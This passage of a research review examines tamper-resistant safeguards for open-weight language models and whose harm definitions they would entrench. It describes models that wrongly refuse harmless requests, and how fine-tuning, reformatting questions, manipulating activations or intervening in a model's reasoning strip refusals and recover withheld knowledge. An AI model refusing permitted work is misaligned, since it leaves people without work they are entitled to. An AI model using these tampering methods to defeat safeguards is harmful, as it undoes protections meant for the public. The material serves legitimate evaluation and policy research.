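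Qi and colleagues chose these two methods because both papers state which attacks the defence covers and when it fails. They compare this to the certification of safes. A safe rated TL-15 has to withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and the rating covers nothing more. They likewise tested each defence almost entirely against the kind of fine-tuning it was claimed to resist, varying small details of the tests.

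### Running the same attack again

Fine-tuning normally shuffles the training examples into random order. Rosati and colleagues turned shuffling off in their tests of representation noising, so each attack gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues used the same model, code, data and settings, but shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs scored almost as high as the undefended Llama-2-7B-chat. The original scores of 0.08 to 0.13 were reproducible with shuffling off and fell within the range of the new runs.

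TAR had the same problem. Before any attack, its biosecurity version scored about 25% on the blocked questions, the level expected from guessing. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of three attacks recovered nothing and that the third raised the score to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of each exceeded 60%, not far below the score of the model without a safeguard.

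Qi and colleagues conclude that a test has to allow for chance. Both defences would look better if they were judged by the average of five runs instead of the best, but someone who wants a retrained model needs only one good run and can discard the rest.

### Other software and other settings

Both original teams had written their own training programs. Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks with a standard Hugging Face program that many people use and have improved. With it, the model defended by representation noising became as vulnerable as the undefended one, and attacks on TAR succeeded more reliably. The programs also differed in a few minor ways, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows that two versions of nominally the same attack can lead to different conclusions about a defence. A novelist would probably use the standard program anyway, and would therefore have the stronger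 attack.

Small changes to the training settings also affected the results. One of the original attacks used to test TAR gave erratic results and sometimes failed, while a close variant worked consistently. Qi and colleagues traced the difference to the first few steps of fine-tuning, when TAR produced extremely large gradients that they suspect damaged the model. Much of the protection seemed to depend on this instability and largely disappeared when training stayed stable. They recommend that testers work out how a defence works and design attacks specifically for it. They also recommend that developers state which tools an attacker may use and thoroughly test the attacks those tools allow.

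Qi and colleagues also object to averaging results across attacks, and argue that a security claim should emphasise the worst case. The earlier TAR paper reported its main result as a mean over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations of fine-tuning on a single dataset. Only two used parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Both broke the defence but barely affected the mean.

### Asking in a different format

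Qi and colleagues found one weakness without retraining the model. Evaluators usually run WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, by giving the model a bare multiple-choice question and checking which of the four letters it assigns the highest probability. Qi and colleagues instead put the same questions in Llama's ordinary chat format and let the model answer in its own words. GPT-4o and human graders then determined which option each answer meant. The first published version of TAR's biosecurity model scored above 45% this way, compared with about 25% in the usual format.

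The model had therefore kept more of the blocked knowledge than the original test revealed. No tester can try every phrasing of a question, but Qi and colleagues suggest trying at least a few reasonable ones. The TAR team had meanwhile released a second version of the model on its own initiative, and that version did not have the weakness.

### Damage to the rest of the model

Qi and colleagues then ran both versions of the biosecurity model through a wider set of tests than the TAR paper had used. Nobody had tampered with any of these models. Higher scores are better on the first three tests in the table, and lower scores are better on the last two, which measure the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils.

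| Test (%) | No safeguard | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests fulfilled (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| Harmful requests fulfilled (HEX-PHI) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

The models lost about ten points on MMLU, similar to the loss the original paper had reported, but their other problems were worse. They often produced nonsense on tasks that required written answers. They also fulfilled more harmful requests than before, possibly because the new training had eroded the older refusal training.

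Qi and colleagues wrote 100 harmless questions related to the blocked subject, such as "What is microbiology?", to test how the safeguard affected the answers. They measured fluency by how poorly a small language model, GPT-2, predicted the answers, so a lower score means more fluent text. The score was 3.8 without a safeguard, 5.0 with the first version and 16.4 with the second, which hid the dangerous knowledge better but made answers about ordinary biology much less fluent.

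Side effects this large also limit how far such a safeguard could entrench a norm, because few people would adopt a model that fails almost every school mathematics problem when the same model is available without the safeguard.

### Whether the knowledge was gone

Both methods are presented as ways to remove information from a model. Qi and colleagues propose checking this by fine-tuning the model on unrelated text. If the model has really lost its knowledge of a subject, this training should not restore it, because the text contains nothing about that subject.

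Both models failed these tests. After fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples, the model defended by representation noising largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions. The TAR model largely recovered its accuracy on the blocked questions after fine-tuning on text that the method was not meant to affect. The result for representation noising is consistent with Rosati and colleagues' own finding that a probe could distinguish harmful from harmless text almost as well after the defence as before. Qi and colleagues advise against using words such as "forgetting" and "unlearning" for methods of this kind.

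This means that people who want to change a norm could sometimes lift a restriction by accident while training a model for something else. But when Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned their biosecurity model on economics, its score on the blocked questions hardly changed.

### How TAR's claim shrank

According to Qi and colleagues, the original version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (TAR) claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. The current version's abstract claims "hundreds of steps", and an appendix describes two faults that the TAR team found between the two versions.

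One fault was contaminated data. TAR training includes ordinary instructions meant to preserve the model's general ability, but these contained much of the material the model was supposed to lose. That explains the weakness to the chat format. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) announced the fault on 14 October 2024 in *tamper-resistance*, the online repository for TAR's code, and released the retrained second version.

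The other fault concerned the order of the training examples. Qi and colleagues reported that TAR's results varied with this order, and the TAR team confirmed it. A standard piece of software had been replacing the team's chosen random seeds with a default, so the test attacks presented their data only in orders already used to train the defence.

After correcting the fault, the team repeated a 1,000-step attack five times. The attacker made no real progress for about 500 steps in any run, then the runs diverged. The current paper therefore makes its main claim for 500 steps, a tenth of the 5,000 first claimed, and averages each attack over three seeds. The team deserves credit for publishing the correction. The 500 steps are still far more than the 64 in the simulated attacks used in training.

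Other defences have the same problem as TAR. In their review of open problems, Casper and colleagues observed that papers on tampering defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers found that the best defences withstand several hundred. Step counts are a rough measure because steps vary in how many examples they process and how far they move the weights. A defender can therefore truthfully report a high count by testing against weak attack settings.

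A single count also omits how a safeguard changes during retraining. The TamperTest benchmark measures the safeguard throughout the process. This is useful because a test that stopped at 500 steps would miss the later divergence in TAR's corrected results.

### A common test for 21 models

Qi and colleagues examined two defences closely. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built TamperBench, which applies a common test to 21 open-weight models, partly in response to the gap that Casper and colleagues had described. The models have up to 8 billion parameters and come from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Some have only been pretrained, some have been trained further, and five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added a defence.

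The benchmark applies nine kinds of tampering to each model. Two use harmless fine-tuning to represent users who damage a safeguard by accident, six use deliberate fine-tuning on harmful data, and one disturbs the model's activations while it runs. For each kind of tampering on each model, an automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings. Hossain and colleagues reported the most harmful result among those in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU.

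That limit keeps the test realistic. Without it, the search favoured settings that made a model agree to everything while severely reducing its ability. One Qwen model with 8 billion parameters scored as very harmful, but its MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%, so it would have been of little use to anyone.

The harmfulness score, StrongREJECT, runs from 0 to 1. It combines whether the model complies with a harmful request and how specific and convincing its answer is, so it is not an attack success rate. All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74. For the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, worst-case scores were between 0.86 and 0.90, and average scores over the deliberate kinds of tampering were between 0.82 and 0.85.

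The six kinds of harmful fine-tuning had mean scores between 0.76 and 0.84. Since most methods work, an attacker hardly needs to search for the right one. The kind with the highest mean combines fine-tuning with a jailbreak, and it was the most damaging attack for 14 of the 21 models. Disturbing the activations had a comparatively mild effect on the larger models. Harmless fine-tuning also raised harmfulness, as earlier studies had found.

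Ordinary safety training had no consistent effect on tamper resistance. In the Qwen3 family, models with further training after pretraining usually ended up somewhat less harmful than those without it. The pattern was reversed in the Llama family, apparently because the further training had made the models better at answering questions in general, including harmful ones. Llama models with and without the further training had similar refusal rates after tampering.

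The team had some stake in the results. It includes Casper, two developers of one of the defences tested, and a developer of the attack found to be the most severe. However, that defence did poorly, which suggests the team was fair.

### What the defences achieved

Hossain and colleagues tested the five defended models exactly as their developers had published them. The models used circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues compared with filtering; CRL, a refinement of circuit breaking; ReFAT, which simulates the loss of refusals during training; LAT, which disturbs the model's activations during training; and TAR. Hossain and colleagues saw partial improvements only with CRL and TAR.

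CRL helped against accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning, after which the average harmfulness score was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. After deliberate tampering, both models averaged 0.85, and the worst-case score was 0.87 with CRL and 0.88 without it.

TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12, the clearest effect of the five, but capability again fell sharply. Before any tampering, the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, while CRL and the undefended model scored about 45%. Some of the loss came from answers that didn't name a letter, but more lenient grading raised the score only to 24%. The 10% limit applied to each model's own starting score, so the tampered TAR model was also weak.

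The result for TAR may understate how well the method works, for two reasons. First, when Hossain and colleagues scored the answers with a different automatic grader, TAR's average under deliberate tampering was 0.41, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model and 0.70 for CRL. The size of TAR's measured benefit depends heavily on the grader. Second, they compare the model's loss of ability with figures for TAR's biosecurity version. If they tested that version, its developers had trained it to withhold biology knowledge, not to refuse harmful requests in general, and a test of refusals would only partly measure what it was trained to do.

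The researchers also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models with 8 billion parameters, using the settings in the original papers. The table shows how the defences performed under deliberate tampering.

| Defence | Effect on average harmfulness after deliberate tampering |
|---|---|
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | Within 0.04 of the undefended model on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B |
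| TAR | Fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with no effect on the other two models |
| CTRL, T-Vaccine | Still at least 0.70, with general ability on the Llama models down from 38–46% to 7–9% |

Booster's failure is striking because it had nearly matched the best defence in Sanyal and colleagues' tests of AntiDote, where only a fifth of the attacker's data was harmful. CTRL's poor results may be partly due to the data or settings used in the reconstruction, since ordinary training on the same data damaged the model just as badly.

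Published settings might also suit a new model poorly, and several of these defences were designed for weaker attacks. Hossain and colleagues therefore tuned Booster and a version of TAR against a weakened attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. This helped in some cases. With tuned Booster, harmfulness after the weakened attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. With the tuned version of TAR, it fell from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After full-strength harmful fine-tuning, harmfulness was at least 0.82 with every version of both defences, tuned or not.

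### What TamperBench leaves out

Hossain and colleagues briefly checked whether larger models behave differently, using 30 search trials per test instead of 40 and only one or two kinds of harmful fine-tuning. Size alone gave no protection, as Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and 0.88 in two tests, compared with 0.81 and 0.89 for the smaller Qwen model. None of these larger models had a special defence, so the check did not test whether TAR or CRL would work better at that scale.

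The main results use one measure of harmfulness, StrongREJECT, and one of general ability, which has 560 questions. Other harmfulness benchmarks agreed only moderately with StrongREJECT, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.71. The results therefore can't support a precise ranking of the defences, but where scores exceeded 0.8, a different benchmark is unlikely to show that the defence worked.

A more important limit is that TamperBench tests only refusal safeguards. The researchers say that it could also evaluate models that never learned a subject, such as the filtered ones in *Deep Ignorance*, but they did not test any. The results therefore do not address the claim that filtering withstands 10,000 steps. The benchmark also omits SEAM and SpecDef, although it includes SDD, which likewise makes a model deteriorate under harmful fine-tuning.

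TamperBench focuses on refusals, which makes it more relevant to contested norms than to biosecurity. A rule against explicit fiction is a refusal safeguard, and the benchmark's results suggest that someone with suitable data could remove such a rule from every model tested. This evidence is indirect, because TamperBench scores answers to harmful requests and not, for instance, the quality of explicit fiction. Still, it would be surprising if a defence blocked explicit fiction more reliably than the material it was trained to block.

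### Tampering without retraining

Most of these tests assume that the attacker fine-tunes the model. In one set of tests in 2026, changes that required no retraining raised attack success rates on defended models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, tests three models: a recent Qwen model, a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard, and SafeLM, whose developers wrote rules of conduct into the pretraining data. Harmful answers increased substantially when the researchers manipulated either the text given to the model or its internal activations, even though two of the safeguards were meant to make the model harder to corrupt.

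A self-destructive safeguard reacts only to training, which makes the result less surprising. SEAM, too, had offered little protection against direct edits to the weights.

The paper says that resistance to fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance, and recommends that developers test prompts, activations and weights before release and have safeguards at each level. This seems right, since an attacker will choose whichever route is easiest. By this standard TamperBench has a gap, because eight of its nine kinds of tampering are fine-tuning and only one acts on activations. That one had a comparatively mild effect, but other manipulations of activations may do more, so the result does not show that models are safe from tampering at that level.

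### Higher costs and later patches

Defenders reply to such results that a safeguard can be useful without being unbreakable. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* describes TAR as a way to raise an adversary's initial costs, used alongside other measures. Qi and colleagues agree that current defences may do this in some cases, and say that their own worst-case tests do not address it. They would also count protection against accidental damage as progress, as long as developers claim no more than that.

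The results support the reply only for attackers with small budgets. Tuned Booster was effective on one model against a short attack with little harmful data, and CRL reduced the damage from harmless fine-tuning. More determined users needed only slightly more effort. They could break representation noising or TAR with up to five attempts instead of one, or by switching to standard software. In TamperBench, four of the seven rebuilt defences left the average score of deliberate attacks almost unchanged on two models, so an attacker would have needed to search little more than on an undefended model. TAR did somewhat better, but it reduced general ability, which would affect every user.

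A tuned defence might stop a publisher from training a model on a back catalogue with a few love scenes, but not a novelist from training one on nothing but romance fiction. So the safeguard would mainly affect people who had not set out to change the contested norm.

The other reply is that developers can patch weaknesses once they know about them. The TAR team largely blocked one successful attack by adding a short form of it to the training, and removed the weakness to the chat format by cleaning the contaminated data. The second version also fulfilled fewer harmful requests than the first.

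But the second version's defence failed when Qi and colleagues repeated the original attacks, and its answers to basic biology questions were far less fluent. Each patch dealt with a known attack but left the model open to others not yet found. Qi and colleagues see a precedent in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. After a decade of work, defences published at leading conferences in that field still regularly fail when somebody adapts the attack a little.

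## Whose definition of harm would be made durable

Representation noising, TAR and SEAM guard against whatever the harm dataset marks as harmful, so the choice of examples decides which norms they protect. Researchers often reuse collections of examples that other teams made for ordinary safety training, and so adopt those teams' judgements about harm.

### What BeaverTails marks as harmful

Rosati and colleagues trained representation noising on the BeaverTails dataset, and Wang and colleagues used the same dataset for SEAM. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), whose lead author later worked on elasticity, built BeaverTails at Peking University. They took provocative questions from Anthropic's tests of its own models and from a Chinese safety test, and generated answers with a small language model. Labellers then judged 99,734 pairs of questions and answers, and about 55% of their labels were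 "unsafe".

A pair counts as unsafe if it falls into at least one of 14 categories:

- hate speech and offensive language
- discrimination, stereotypes and injustice
- violence, aiding and abetting, and incitement
- financial crime, property crime and theft
- privacy violation
- drug abuse, weapons and banned substances
- non-violent unethical behaviour
- sexually explicit and adult content
- controversial topics and politics
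- misinformation about ethics, laws and safety
- terrorism and organized crime
- self-harm
- animal abuse
- child abuse

Hardly anyone wants a model that helps with child abuse or terrorism, but the instructions to the labellers show that at least four of the categories cover contested matters.

| Category | Examples in the instructions |
|---|---|
| Controversial topics and politics | Strong opinions on current politics, public figures or eating dog meat |
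| Sexually explicit and adult content | Erotic short stories and adult toys, listed alongside rape and sexual harassment |
| Drug abuse, weapons and banned substances | Marijuana, laughing gas, illegal gun-making |
| Non-violent unethical behaviour | Teaching people to swear, pranks, plagiarism, leaking secrets |

Other contested norms are harder to spot because they appear under categories whose names sound uncontroversial. The instructions for the violence category list arson, rape, and encouraging users to join demonstrations. The instructions for discrimination state that some racial statistics are highly controversial even when correct, and that a model should be cautious with data about disadvantaged groups.

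Under the politics category, an answer is safe if it stays neutral and presents both sides, and unsafe if it expresses a strong opinion. The instructions exempt questions the research team considers settled, such as whether Hitler was a bad person. A durable safeguard trained on these labels could therefore let a model discuss a border dispute but prevent a community from training the model to argue the community's case. It would also preserve the team's view of which questions are settled.

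The main tests of both defences apparently used the whole collection. If so, the researchers have already tried to make contested norms durable, though only in experimental models. They probably did not intend to take a position on dog meat. The effect on those norms is unknown, because neither team reports results for political opinions.

### Who decided what was harmful

Ji and colleagues hired 70 full-time labellers through a data company. All had at least a college education and good English, and they were probably based in China, since the paper compares their pay with Beijing's minimum wage. The company chose them from about 200 candidates, using a test that required 90% agreement with the research team's answers.

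The research team rejected every batch of labels in the first two weeks. Labellers and researchers disagreed about whether a wrong answer is a harmful one, and about how a model should handle subjects such as marijuana legalization and gun control. Agreement rose from between 60% and 70% to around 90% over two months, improving after the team split the single judgement of harm into 14 narrower ones. This improvement shows that the labellers learned the researchers' standards, not that they independently reached the same view.

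The labellers agreed on whether a pair was safe 81.68% of the time. Two people who labelled at random, each calling 55% of pairs unsafe, would agree about 51% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²), so the actual rate is about 63% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. When the labellers ranked answers by harmlessness, they agreed only 60.91% of the time. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the labellers' similar cultural backgrounds may have narrowed the range of preferences in the data.

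The choice of categories also affects the labels. *CourtGuard* (2026), which proposes a way to judge text against different written policies without retraining, calls some BeaverTails categories broad and subjective, including politics and non-violent unethical behaviour. These categories can differ from the hazards listed by MLCommons, an industry consortium, so the same answer can be harmful under one list and harmless under the other. A developer can take an afternoon to replace a policy kept outside the model, but one who trains a durable safeguard on either list imposes it on every later user of that model.

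Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach with HH-RLHF, the dataset that supplied the rejected answers for TAR's refusal version. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) write in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they did not try to define harmlessness and largely let workers follow their own intuitions. For the harm data, workers tried to provoke a model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful of two answers. Most worked through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and lived in the United States.

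The workers and Anthropic's researchers agreed on about 63% of a sample of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The sample included comparisons of helpfulness as well as harm, so the figure does not measure disagreement about harm alone. Of 115 surveyed workers from the group that mainly did the harm task, 94 described themselves as white, ten as Black and one as Hispanic. The dataset reflects the intuitions of this group, which did not resemble the US population or the world's.

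*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports that OpenAI chose labellers for an early assistant partly for their agreement on what counts as sensitive speech. The company first told them to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, then reversed the priority for the final evaluations, so a laboratory can evidently change its mind about such norms within one project.

None of these figures shows why people disagreed. The labellers may have differed in politics or culture, or simply found the examples ambiguous, and neither dataset's paper breaks the disagreement down by group. There is more direct evidence of a demographic skew in automatic toxicity detectors, which wrongly flag the speech of marginalised groups more often. Casper and colleagues list bias in content moderation among the difficulties of filtering training data, and describe harmfulness as inherently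 contextual.

WMDP, the test used for TAR's knowledge safeguards, is much narrower. Its questions test technical knowledge and have correct answers, so nobody has to judge whether an opinion is offensive. People can still dispute which facts are dangerous enough to withhold. A biologist who objects to a model losing ordinary cell biology probably agrees with the safeguard's aim but thinks it removes too much.

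### Refusals that reach too far

Training on harm labels can also make a model decline requests that nobody meant to forbid. Bai and colleagues found that a scoring model trained mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful answer. The safest answer is often evasive. BeaverTails tries to counter this by telling labellers to rank useful advice above a bare refusal.

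Automatic filters make similar mistakes. Ji and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool on answers to provocative questions about adult content. It flagged 20% of one model's answers and 10% of another's, although human labellers, GPT-4 and the team's own classifier had judged all the flagged answers safe. The category had only ten questions, so these rates amount to one or two answers per model. They illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

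Larger tests also found mistaken refusals in models defended by representation noising and SEAM. A hospital using an ordinary open-weight model can train such refusals out. A durable safeguard could preserve them along with the intended refusals, and the hospital would have no way to appeal to the people who labelled the data. But this may not happen with every method. Further training on sensitive but harmless requests halved SEAM's mistaken refusals, so users may be able to correct errors on borderline requests even when the safeguard still blocks clearly harmful ones.

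### Who has a reason to want durability

Developers may want durable safeguards because they fear lawsuits. Qi and colleagues describe a legal argument that a developer could be liable for negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, if it released a model whose safeguards anyone could easily remove and harm resulted. They also cite SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed such liability for severe harms. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

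Fear of liability might lead developers to build durable limits on more than weapons. Courts also hear claims about defamation, copyright and sexual images of real people, and a cautious legal department might want such limits on anything that could lead to a claim. Explicit fiction about invented adults carries little legal risk in many countries, but a developer might still block it if its training method could not reliably separate such fiction from legally riskier material.

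Durable safeguards could also enforce terms that licences alone cannot. Özcan and colleagues point to reports that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, although the licence prohibited military use. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that use restrictions often disappear when somebody uploads a modified version to a model-sharing site. A company that has failed to enforce its licence has an obvious reason to try building the same restrictions into the weights.

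Regulators have a different motive for wanting durable safeguards, since they cannot order the recall of a model that thousands of people have copied. Some supporters of openness may want them too. Qi and colleagues warn that if nobody can build meaningful safeguards and the risks keep growing, governments may heavily restrict or ban open-weight models. A researcher who dislikes built-in limits might still prefer a model with one durable restriction to no model.

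A government with content rules can already punish a company that runs a non-compliant chatbot, but it has much less power over people who run a model privately at home and over users abroad. A norm that is hard to remove from the model could constrain both groups. Of the actors considered here, such a government has the clearest reason to make a contested norm tamper-resistant.

### What laws and proposals ask for

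*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* comes closest of any proposal to requiring tamper resistance. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, wrote it with the model developer Z.AI. Developers who follow this voluntary framework simulate fine-tuning and other tampering before release, and judge the remaining risk partly by how long the safeguards would last. They suspend the release if the model crosses a red line for cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, or loss of human control over AI. The framework describes tamper-resistant training as promising but not yet robust.

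Özcan and colleagues propose tying how openly a model is released to how safe it has been shown to be, so that a developer would release a riskier model only to some users or not at all. This approach controls who gets the weights without setting rules for what the model may say.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, including openly licensed ones, it covers evaluations, adversarial testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The Act is written with modification in mind, so a company that changes a model substantially can become its legal provider and take on the corresponding duties.

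China regulates content directly. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require adherence to "core socialist values". Among other things, they prohibit content that incites the overthrow of the state, damages the country's image or is obscene. According to Özcan and colleagues, the measures apply to both open and closed models. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research and development that does not reach the public.

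The measures do not require any of these norms to survive retraining. A provider that discovers illegal output must correct the fault, and the measures list further training of the model as one way to do so. A safeguard that resisted all change would hinder this correction, especially if the official position on a subject shifted. China's cybersecurity standards committee has also issued guidance on open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* summarises it as calling on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users of risks and specify prohibited uses. The summary mentions no requirement for durable content norms.

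The US order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", concerns only the language models that federal agencies buy. It sets two principles:

- Truth-seeking: a model should answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- Ideological neutrality: a model should be nonpartisan and should not favour what the order calls ideological dogmas, for which its example is diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into the output unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

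Agencies must write these principles into contracts, and a vendor that breaks them can be liable for the cost of removing its system. Vendors can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. The order does not require models to stay neutral after retraining. But a hidden partisan norm that users could not remove would be hard to reconcile with the order, whichever party the norm favoured.

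Both the order and the BeaverTails instructions call for neutrality, but their standards of neutrality probably differ. The instructions tell labellers that a model should not repeat unfavourable statistics about disadvantaged groups without caution. Officials applying the US order might disagree about whether that caution is ideological or its absence is a bias. A developer that made either standard durable would take a side in a dispute that elections and new guidance can reopen.

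No developer or state is publicly known to have applied tamper resistance to a contested norm in a released product. The evidence is limited to what companies disclose, and the documentation that Casper and colleagues reviewed does not mention tamper-resistant training for any purpose. Removing adult websites from pretraining data is more common, though Casper and colleagues note that dataset builders have no standard way of doing so. Such filtering applies a contested norm at an early stage, but it isn't tamper resistance and seems to do little to stop later fine-tuning.

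### A short list of dangers

Developers could keep the benefits of durable safeguards without entrenching contested norms by restricting them to a short list of dangers, such as help with mass-casualty weapons. Making a norm durable takes a choice away from every later user, which is easier to justify when almost nobody with a legitimate purpose wants to choose differently and when one person's misuse could kill thousands who had no say. Neither condition holds for explicit fiction, because novelists have a legitimate purpose in writing it and people can choose not to read it.

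The technical evidence also gives developers a reason to keep the list short. Filtering appears to work better for whole scientific fields than for tendencies such as refusing requests, and every added subject could cause more mistaken refusals and further loss of ability.

Even if people agreed on the categories of harm, they would still disagree about what belongs in each. Biology teachers would argue about whether to include cell biology, and security trainees about hacking exercises. Persuasion is even harder to classify, because a campaign group's honest attempt to change minds may look much the same in a harm dataset as automated deception of voters, which most people oppose. A government could use the red line on persuasion against its critics more easily than any other in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

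### Whether the list would grow

Critics of the short list can reply that it would grow. A developer that has built the tools to protect one norm can protect another by adding data. Representation noising needed few extra examples to cover a new collection. Researchers have suggested covering legal and financial uses, and have tested durable restrictions on nudity and on imitating an artist. Each of these extensions has a rationale, and lawyers, advertisers and officials would offer reasons for others.

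The list could also grow without anyone deciding to extend it. A developer might use BeaverTails for convenience and bring in its rules on politics, or the safeguard might spread to subjects outside its training data, as representation noising did with categories withheld from training. Additions can also be deliberate, even in careful proposals. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* provides for updating its list of risks as new ones emerge, which is sensible for genuine dangers but means somebody must decide what qualifies.

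This argument shows only that the list would be easy to extend. Researchers have so far only suggested extensions or tested them in experiments. Current methods are also too weak and too damaging to make a long list attractive, although better methods would remove that obstacle.

For the most serious dangers, a developer may have good reason to keep its harm dataset secret, because the dataset could itself be a guide to causing harm. Without publication, the public cannot see what the developer chose to block or confirm that the dataset contains only weapons material. Independent auditors could inspect it in confidence. They could also fine-tune the finished model on lawful explicit fiction or political argument and report whether it resists the training, which would catch effects that no list of blocked categories reveals.

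### The developer's product and the user's copy

Others see no need for an agreed list, because developers may choose the norms of their own products. A software company can decline to help people write erotica, just as a publisher can refuse to print it. After blocking gender identification in a small model, Henderson and colleagues similarly left the choice of values to the model's creator. Letting developers choose also avoids giving a committee or government the power to decide which norms are acceptable.

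This is a strong defence of ordinary safety training, but a weaker one of tamper resistance, which limits what other people can do with copies they already have. A company that trains its model not to write love scenes is making a decision about its own product. If it also stops the novelist from retraining a downloaded copy, it is deciding about her work on her own computer too. Developers can answer that nobody has to download the model, which is more convincing if she has a comparable alternative.

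Tamper resistance also conflicts with a common understanding of openness. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. The definition requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share a system. They must be free to modify it for any purpose, expressly including to change its output, and tamper-resistant training aims to prevent some of those changes.

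The definition does not mention tamper resistance, so a developer could argue that a hardened model complies because the licence still permits every modification, even if some are difficult. But the definition also requires the form of the system that people would prefer to modify, and users do not receive that form if the developer keeps an unhardened version for its own engineers and releases only the hardened one. This objection applies to a safeguard against nerve agents as much as to one against love scenes, because "any purpose" has no exception for widely agreed dangers. Supporters of a short list therefore have to argue for an exception or give up the label.

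Most developers would lose little by giving up the label. Özcan and colleagues point out that many supposedly open releases leave out training data or code and would not meet the definition anyway. A developer could describe a hardened model as open-weight and state which changes it resists, so that people would know before building on it. The developer could also give vetted researchers the unhardened version, much as some proposals for staged release give them early access. That would help a university more than the novelist, who would need the developer's permission to depart from the developer's norm.

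## Whether a contested norm could become permanent

The novelist would not need the developer's permission if she could remove the norm herself. The most durable safeguards so far make it hard to recover technical knowledge. A rule against love scenes governs how a model behaves rather than what it knows, so it may not last as long as those safeguards.

### Knowledge and norms under the same method

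TAR, the method that trains a model against simulated attacks, allows a rough comparison, because *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* reports both a knowledge version and a refusal version. Without a safeguard, the model answered 70.5% of the biosecurity questions correctly. The TAR version answered 35.2% after attack, and guessing would give 25%. The attacked model therefore had this share of the unprotected model's margin over guessing:

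(35.2 − 25) / (70.5 − 25) ≈ 22%

For refusals, attack success after tampering was 72.5% with ordinary refusal training and 63.9% with TAR, a relative cut of:

(72.5 − 63.9) / 72.5 ≈ 12%

The two percentages measure different things. The 22% is the knowledge that remained available, which a defender wants to be low, and the 12% is the improvement TAR made, which a defender wants to be high. The tests also differed, with one using multiple-choice questions after 26 attacks and the other using harmful requests after five.

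A fairer comparison is between TAR and an ordinary safeguard for both biosecurity knowledge and refusals. After attack, biosecurity accuracy was 61.3% with LLMU, an earlier method for removing knowledge. That is 36.3 points above guessing, compared with 10.2 points for TAR. TAR therefore cut the margin above guessing by about 72%, whereas the cut for refusals was 12%.

Some of that gap may come from unequal training. The refusal version had 100 rounds of TAR training and the knowledge version had 750, so a longer run might have made refusals more durable. The knowledge safeguard also looks weaker under repeated attacks. When Qi and colleagues took the best of five runs, accuracy exceeded 60%, restoring at least 77% of the margin over guessing. TAR's figures alone are therefore weak evidence that norms are harder to protect than knowledge, though results from filtering and TamperBench also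 support that conclusion.

### The ability behind a refusal

The difference probably arises because a refusal leaves the model's ability intact, so the novelist has to remove only the refusal.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. When users asked it about the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, it answered that it was not sure how to approach the question. Rager and Bau (2025), in *Auditing AI Bias*, intervened in the reasoning that R1 writes before its answer. The model then gave a detailed account of the protesters' demands, the declaration of martial law and the use of military force, which showed that its weights already contained this history.

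*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* describes an audit of DeepSeek with 646 politically sensitive prompts. Sensitive content often appeared in the model's reasoning, but the final answer left it out or reworded it.

Other failures are harder to classify. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Its developer might have trained it to avoid discussing him, or it might have lacked the facts. Pan and Xu point out that after decades of censorship, some events are largely absent from the Chinese-language text on which developers train models. A user would have to train such a model on the missing history as well as train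 it to answer questions about that history.

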